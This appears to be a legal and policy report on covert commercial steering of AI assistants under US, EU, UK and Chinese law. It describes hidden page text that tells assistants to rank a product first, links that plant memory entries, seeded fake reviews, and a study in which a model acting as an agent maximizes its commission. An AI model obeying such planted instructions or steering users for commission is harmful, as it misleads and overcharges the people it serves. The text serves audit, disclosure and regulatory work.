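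Chinese advertising law also treats boasting more strictly than American law does. China's Advertising Law prohibits "best" and similar superlatives, with some exceptions. On June 3, 2026, the national market regulator issued its first guide to advertisements that cite outside data, partly to stop companies from commissioning rankings that they would win. 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026) explain in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* that a company cannot use the exception for such claims if it is "first" only in an area smaller than a province or in a product category narrower than the official industry classifications. The guide covers advertisements, not AI answers, but it would affect a seller that named itself the best mattress maker for side sleepers in one city and planted the ranking for assistants to find.

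Undisclosed paid promotion in AI answers is already a public issue in China. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025), an incident record from November 2025, describes Chinese investigations that found it. The record's AI-generated summary attributes the embedded advertisements to the AI platforms, but it also describes businesses using GEO to manipulate those platforms. The difference matters legally because it determines whether the platform knew there was a payment to label.

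Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that a televised consumer rights gala on March 15, 2026 exposed companies that fabricated promotional content to influence AI answers. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, notes in *Regulating AI Marketing in China* that a similar exposé of targeted advertising on the same programme a decade earlier preceded several enforcement campaigns, and it expects the same for AI marketing. The China Advertising Association and the social media platform Xiaohongshu were among those that responded with standards or enforcement, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026). These reports are better evidence of official concern than of how a court would decide a particular case.

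It is harder for providers to disclaim responsibility in China than in the United States. China's 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible, as producers of online content, for what their services generate, so a provider could not easily argue that it had only passed on the supplement company's words.

### The four cases compared

The table assumes that nobody disclosed the promotion. It rates the seller's conduct in the first three cases and the provider's in the fourth.

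| Case | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unclear |
| Hidden text | Arguable | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Arguable |
| Seeded sources | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Paid provider | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

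## Disclosure, proof and the gaps that remain

A business can usually avoid a charge of hidden promotion by telling people about the promotion. When a hotel chain pays an assistant's provider, the provider can easily disclose the payment because it knows about the money and controls the answer. Disclosure is much harder when an outside seller steers the assistant, because the seller has no access to the conversation and the provider may not know about the steering.

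### The "clear and conspicuous" standard

The Endorsement Guides (eCFR, *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*) define a disclosure as "clear and conspicuous" if it is difficult to miss and ordinary consumers can easily understand it. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, and an online disclosure should be "unavoidable". An influencer's disclosure behind a link marked "more" does not meet the standard if people can see the endorsement without clicking.

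The Consumer Reviews Rule is more explicit about disclosure. According to the text attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a disclosure fails if the consumer has to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. The Rule does not cover the "Summarize with AI" button, but it suggests that the FTC would give little weight to the argument that readers could have hovered over the link and read the prompt.

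The mattress maker can't meet this standard alone. A notice on its product page would not reach a shopper who never opens the page, and if the maker asked assistants to repeat the notice, some would leave it out. The Guides treat a disclosure as inadequate if it is clear on a computer but not on a smartphone, because some people will see the advertisement on their phones. By the same reasoning, a seller that writes text for assistants should bear the risk that its disclosure never reaches the shopper. It would be harsh to put that risk on a blogger who wrote a proper commission notice for human readers and never tried to influence an assistant.

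### Four ways to tell the user

A "Sponsored" label in the answer is a suitable way to disclose the hotel chain's payment. It does little about the mattress maker's hidden line, because the provider would have to detect the line before it could label the answer. A provider that detects a hidden command or knows a review is fake should ignore it, which leaves nothing to label. Labels are useful mainly for influence that is acceptable once people know about it, such as a paid placement or a sponsored review by someone who tried the product. A general warning that sources may be promotional would be accurate but would not help the shopper identify which recommendation to doubt.

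A list of sources is of limited use to her, because neither the page with the white text nor the fake reviews would look suspicious if she opened them. A list that she has to click to open would also not meet the Consumer Reviews Rule's standard. A source list is mainly useful to investigators and competitors, who can use it to find pages to inspect.

Notices work better for saved memory, the one case of outside steering in which the provider has all the information it needs. When a reader clicks the financial blog's button, the provider can tell that the prompt came from a link. It could explain that the link contains an instruction to remember the blog as a trusted source, and save the entry only if the reader agrees.

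A notice at the time of the click would not be enough, though. Under the Guides, an influencer cannot disclose a sponsor only on her profile page, because people who see her posts could miss it. Someone who asks about savings a month after clicking a button could also have forgotten the notice. The assistant should mention the memory again when it affects a recommendation.

The last option is a machine-readable tag on web pages. Publishers can already mark a paid link as "sponsored" in a page's code. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assistants show a commercial label when a source behind the answer carries such a mark or contains links with the tracking codes that websites use to earn commission. The proposal limits labels to clear signals like these because guessing would often mislabel honest publishers' pages as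 commercial.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 answers rely on a paid source, and 40 of those sources carry a tag. A provider that relies on tags labels 40 answers, nearly all correctly. A provider that guesses from writing style might catch 80 of the 100, but if it also wrongly labels 90 of the other 900 answers, more than half of its labels will be false. Relying on tags is better for honest publishers, but the 60 paid sources without a tag would look more independent than before. A legal duty to tag, like the payola-style reporting duty, would help only if regulators punished people who left the tag out.

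### How many questions an audit needs

A regulator that suspects steering can ask an assistant the same questions many times and count its recommendations. The answers vary between runs, so a small difference in the counts may be due to chance. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) points out that this variation also makes it hard to reproduce a single bad answer or verify that it broke a rule.

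Suppose an assistant recommends the maker's mattress in 20% of answers when it reads a clean copy of the product page, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25% when it reads the version with the hidden line. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of queries in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

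The auditor would need about 2,180 queries in total. On average, the mattress would appear in 218 answers in the clean group and about 273 in the other. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Recommendation rate without the line | Rate with the line | Queries needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | about 6,500 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
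| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Strong steering is therefore cheap to detect, but a two-point shift could go unnoticed even though it might be worth a lot to a seller across millions of conversations. Wen and colleagues estimate that an outside audit through the companies' public programming interfaces costs roughly $50 to $300, so cost is not the main obstacle.

Finding a fair comparison is harder. An outside auditor cannot remove the hidden line from the maker's live website. If the maker deletes the line, the auditor can compare answers before and after, but the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. The auditor could instead give the model saved copies of the page with and without the line, as experimenters do, but this leaves out the search engine and memory that real users have.

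Even the wording of a question can change the result. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, each in an original and a paraphrased version. On the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed which websites the answer cited. An auditor should therefore use identical questions in both groups, and enough different questions to show that the result doesn't depend on one of them. Someone who checks 20 brands at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm even if nobody has steered the answers.

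An audit that uses new accounts will miss the button case, because the planted memory is in the accounts of people who clicked the button. The best evidence would be the memory entry, with its date and the link that created it. Only the user and the provider have access to that, so a regulator would need users who volunteer their records or a legal demand for the provider's.

### TourMart, a test for commission steering

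*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to audit travel assistants that earn commission. A small language model, playing a travel agent told to maximize commission, wrote messages recommending combinations of hotel and flight. A second model, playing the traveller, read each message and scored how well the trip seemed to fit, how trustworthy the message seemed, and how risky and urgent the purchase seemed. A fixed formula then combined those scores with the price and the trip's value to decide whether the traveller accepted.

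Liu repeated each test with the same traveller and trip, but replaced the sales message with a bare statement of the price, commission rate and extras. With one model as the reader, 12 of 143 travellers accepted only after the sales message and one accepted only after the bare statement, a net difference of 7.7 percentage points. With another model, five accepted only after the sales message and none only after the bare statement, too few to rule out chance. In a larger sample of 270, the counts were eight and none, a statistically significant difference of about 3 points.

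The paper suggests that a company could report such a result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That would mislead a board of directors, because Liu chose borderline trips, where a small push could change the decision. No real person booked anything. The two messages also differed in length and content, so the test does not isolate the effect of persuasion.

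TourMart's paired comparison is useful because it changes the message while keeping the traveller and the trip the same. A provider could apply the same method to outside text by storing the pages behind an answer, removing the suspicious line and running the question again. TourMart tests only steering by the travel company, which already knows its own commission rates.

### From a changed answer to a culprit

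An audit may show that an assistant favours one hotel but not why, which Camargo (2026) calls the "Inference Attribution Problem" in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model would recommend a hotel in 20% of answers on its own, and the provider's software raises the figure to 25% by adjusting the odds of each word as the model writes. Another model might recommend the hotel 25% of the time because of its training alone. Camargo proves that an unadjusted model that looks identical from outside can always exist if the original model could have produced the altered answers. Hidden instructions or planted web pages could also produce the same figure.

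A statistical result gives the FTC a reason to demand contracts, ranking software and records of what the assistant read, but it does not prove that the provider took money. The proof assumes that the auditor sees only the assistant's answers. A copy of the page containing the hidden line, or an email about the hotel chain's payment, would remove much of the uncertainty.

The FTC must also show who planted any outside text. The website's editing records should show who added a hidden line to the mattress maker's own product page. A comment on the sleep forum could have come from a rival, so payment records and login details would be much better evidence of who wrote it than its praise for the mattress. If a rival did write it, the FTC could pursue the rival for deception instead.

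Privacy rules may make this evidence harder to keep. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would generally require AI companies to delete chat logs within two years. This requirement is a sensible protection for users, but it could destroy the record of a memory that steered someone's savings for five years. A provider could keep the memory's origin and date without keeping the rest of the conversation.

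### What the FTC can make a seller pay

Even a proven violation may not bring much of a penalty. The FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction, to sue Scott Tucker over deceptive payday loans, and a trial court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction stops future conduct and does not include refunds or the surrender of past profits. Section 13(b) had been the FTC's main way of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

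The FTC can still obtain refunds from the mattress maker, but slowly. It would have to win an administrative case, wait for its order to become final, and then ask a court for relief under section 19 by showing that the maker's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Without that relief, the maker might have to delete the hidden line but keep everything it earned from the line. If it made $60,000 in profit that way, an order to delete the line would be a weak deterrent.

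The supplement company is in a worse position if its fake reviews violate the Consumer Reviews Rule, because the U.S. Code's *Civil actions for violations of rules and cease and desist orders* lets the FTC go straight to court. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the circumstances fairly imply that the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct.

Civil penalties are available in two other situations. The first is a breach of an existing order. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* counts each day of continued disobedience as a separate offence. The mattress maker could owe up to $530,880, ten times the $53,088 maximum, if it left the hidden line up for ten days after a final order to remove it.

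In the other situation, the FTC has won a contested administrative case and issued a final order condemning a practice. It can then seek penalties from anyone outside the original case who later engages in that practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. But the U.S. Code excludes consent orders, the usual result of a settlement. One contested victory over a hidden instruction would therefore deter other sellers more than several settlements would, though litigation would take longer and the FTC might lose.

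Consumers can usually sue under state law, but small losses and arbitration clauses limit how often they will.

### Six gaps in American law

In most of these situations, no rule clearly covers what happened, but the FTC has a reasonable argument under Section 5 that the conduct was unlawful.

| Situation | What American law leaves open |
|---|---|
| Steering without payment | Payola law and sponsorship rules require something of value to change hands. The mattress maker can hide a line on its own page without paying anyone. |
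| True but covert statements | The Lanham Act needs a false or misleading statement of fact, and unfairness needs substantial injury. A hidden request to remember a reliable blog may involve neither. |
| Tool sellers | The FTC must show that a tool is deceptive as supplied or that its seller had reason to know of the misuse. No rule requires a button's standard label to mention memory. |
| Fooled providers | No federal rule sets a minimum level of protection against embedded instructions, or requires providers to keep a record of them. |
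| Saved memory | No specific rule requires a provider to tell users that a link has changed the assistant's memory, or that the change is affecting later advice. |
| Agents that buy | Deception law asks what a consumer is likely to believe, but the buyer may never read a recommendation. |

The Consumer Reviews Rule covers sellers of fake followers but not sellers of tools that plant memories in AI assistants. It bars anyone from selling followers, likes or views that they know or should know are fake, if buyers could use them to misrepresent their influence for commercial purposes. The FTC does not have to show that a particular buyer fooled anyone. A planted memory that calls a blog trustworthy serves much the same purpose as 10,000 fake followers, but the rule does not cover it because it is not a measure of influence that the public can see. A similar rule for software that secretly writes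 to an assistant's memory would let the FTC avoid many of the arguments it had over Rytr.

Agents that buy things raise a newer problem. Suppose a man authorizes his assistant to buy a month's supply of vitamin D for under $30. The assistant reads a supplement company's five fake reviews, chooses its $28 bottle over an equally good one for $12, and sends him a receipt. He has overpaid by $16 without reading any claim about the vitamins.

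The FTC could argue that the company deceived the man through the assistant acting on his behalf, much as someone can cheat a buyer by lying to the buyer's employee. A court might accept that, but the assistant is not a person and has no beliefs in the ordinary legal sense. Unfairness is a better theory because it depends on injury and does not require a belief. The man could not reasonably have avoided the loss if the assistant was meant to save him from checking reviews, and the fake reviews benefited only the seller. His loss is also easier to measure than the mattress shopper's because the receipt records what he paid.

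Labels in an answer don't help him, because he never sees the answer. A summary before payment would help, particularly if it named the cheaper bottle and explained why the agent rejected it. Machine-readable tags would also be more useful than labels, because the agent could be set to ignore sponsored reviews without asking him to interpret anything.

### Bills and state laws on chatbots

Lawmakers have been active on chatbots, but mostly to address other problems. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws in the twelve states that regulate companion chatbots mainly require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to crises and prevent chatbots from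 posing as licensed professionals.

Laws on commercial chatbots are similar. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human if they might think otherwise, and New Jersey has a narrower duty for sales and advertising. A shopper who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, and these disclosures would not tell her about the mattress maker. Maine's law does not require a plaintiff to prove that the missing disclosure misled or injured anyone, though, and that feature is worth copying.

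Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots allows a company to advertise a product through such a chatbot only if the chatbot clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. It also bars the company from using what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements. The law is a good model for paid recommendations, especially when users are vulnerable. But if a chatbot reads a page about insomnia and follows a hidden instruction to recommend a sleep aid, the company running it has no agreement to disclose and has probably not used the chatbot to advertise.

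Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes proposals in other states that would prohibit companies from using people's messages for advertising. These limits would protect personal data, but an outside seller does not need that data to steer an assistant.

On August 25, 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), which would require companies to disclose when an AI tool provides sponsored content. The Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) describes the bill as targeting responses "influenced by paid commercial arrangements". The hotel chain's placement fits that description. The FTC can probably already challenge the placement, but under a specific disclosure duty the agency would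 not have to prove what travellers expect. The mattress maker's line doesn't fit the description, because the maker has no paid arrangement with anyone.

The New Jersey bill, A5607, takes the opposite approach and focuses on harm. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella reports that it was still in committee in November 2026. If "injury" included overpaying for a mattress, the bill would close the gap for fooled providers, but it would also encourage them to exclude unfamiliar sellers. Courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, so they might limit the bill to physical or psychological harm.

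### Records of what shaped an answer

Camargo suggests requiring providers to prove what software produced their answers. A provider would run its assistant on secure hardware that issues a signed record identifying the model, its settings and any program that adjusts its output. It would also log every change in a form that nobody could alter without detection. Authorised auditors could then compare the software with the provider's declared policy without making trade secrets public. They could also ask the assistant to compare hotel A with hotel B, reverse the order, and check whether it favoured the same hotel both times in a way the facts didn't justify.

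This would make it much harder for a provider to hide the hotel chain's ranking bonus. If the bonus were in the software, auditors could find it, and if the provider secretly added it later, the signed record would no longer match. But a record can only show that the declared software ran and, as Camargo acknowledges, not that the policy was fair. The paper also describes only what providers could do, with no evidence that any of them is secretly steering users.

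When the mattress maker's line steers the assistant, the software may have run exactly as declared. To trace the influence, the provider would also have to keep the pages behind each answer. Wu and Bao go further, proposing that AI systems carrying advertising record which source contributed to each part of an answer. Such a record could trace false praise to the supplement company's reviews, but it would show five websites and not that one company paid for them all. It might miss a hidden command altogether, because "rank this mattress first" can change the order of a list without contributing any words.

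Camargo's proposed disclosure principle would not fill this gap either, because it applies only when "commercial consideration" materially influences a recommendation. Keeping records of outside text needs a different trigger, such as a complaint or a sign that a page contained instructions. A provider could then save the relevant pages without storing every user's questions.

Wen and colleagues would give users more of this information directly. Their proposals include a panel explaining why the assistant gave an answer and a button that shows alternative evidence from a separate search. Regulators would require companies to explain in general terms how they choose sources and which sources are eligible. The alternative search could help a shopper whose first answer relied on a single planted page, but it would help less against a network that had published hundreds of articles. Most participants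 in the e-book experiment also noticed no bias, so they would have had little reason to use the button.

They also discuss the objection that better models will filter out bad sources and make such measures unnecessary. They reply that filters look for false or malicious material, while much commercial influence consists of accurate statements from someone with an undisclosed interest. This reply is persuasive for paid articles. Their proposal to demote websites that use covert tactics is riskier, because a rival could plant text to get a site demoted.

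### A ban on covert instructions

A more direct reform would prohibit the instruction itself. A business could not place an instruction concealed from the people affected if it knew or should have known that the text was likely to make an AI assistant favour its products or change a user's saved memory. The ban would apply even if nobody had paid, the product was good, or the FTC could not find anyone who had followed the advice.

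Such a ban would cover the financial blog's button and the mattress maker's white text. It could also cover a plugin maker that supplied the misleading label and prompt together. Congress could pass the ban, or the FTC could try to adopt it as a rule if it had reason to believe the practice was widespread. A rule would allow civil penalties for a knowing first offence.

A ban should be limited to commercial promotion so that it doesn't cover hidden text that serves other purposes, such as descriptions for blind visitors and traps for automated job applications. It should also exempt security researchers who test an assistant with permission.

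The First Amendment is a smaller obstacle to a ban on hidden commands than to a rule about accurate answers. A hidden command gives the shopper no information, and the government would not have to decide which mattress is best. A seller could still publish any truthful claim in ordinary text. The government would have more trouble justifying a ban on open requests, such as a sentence in black type asking AI assistants to recommend the mattress. Providers can best deal with those by training assistants to ignore them.

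Sellers would presumably respond by replacing commands with claims, which already seem to work better. "Rank this mattress first" might become "independent testers rank this mattress first". If no such testers exist, the claim is false and easier to challenge than the command. But if the seller has paid five real testers without disclosing it, the ban does not apply, and the FTC would again have to look for the contracts.
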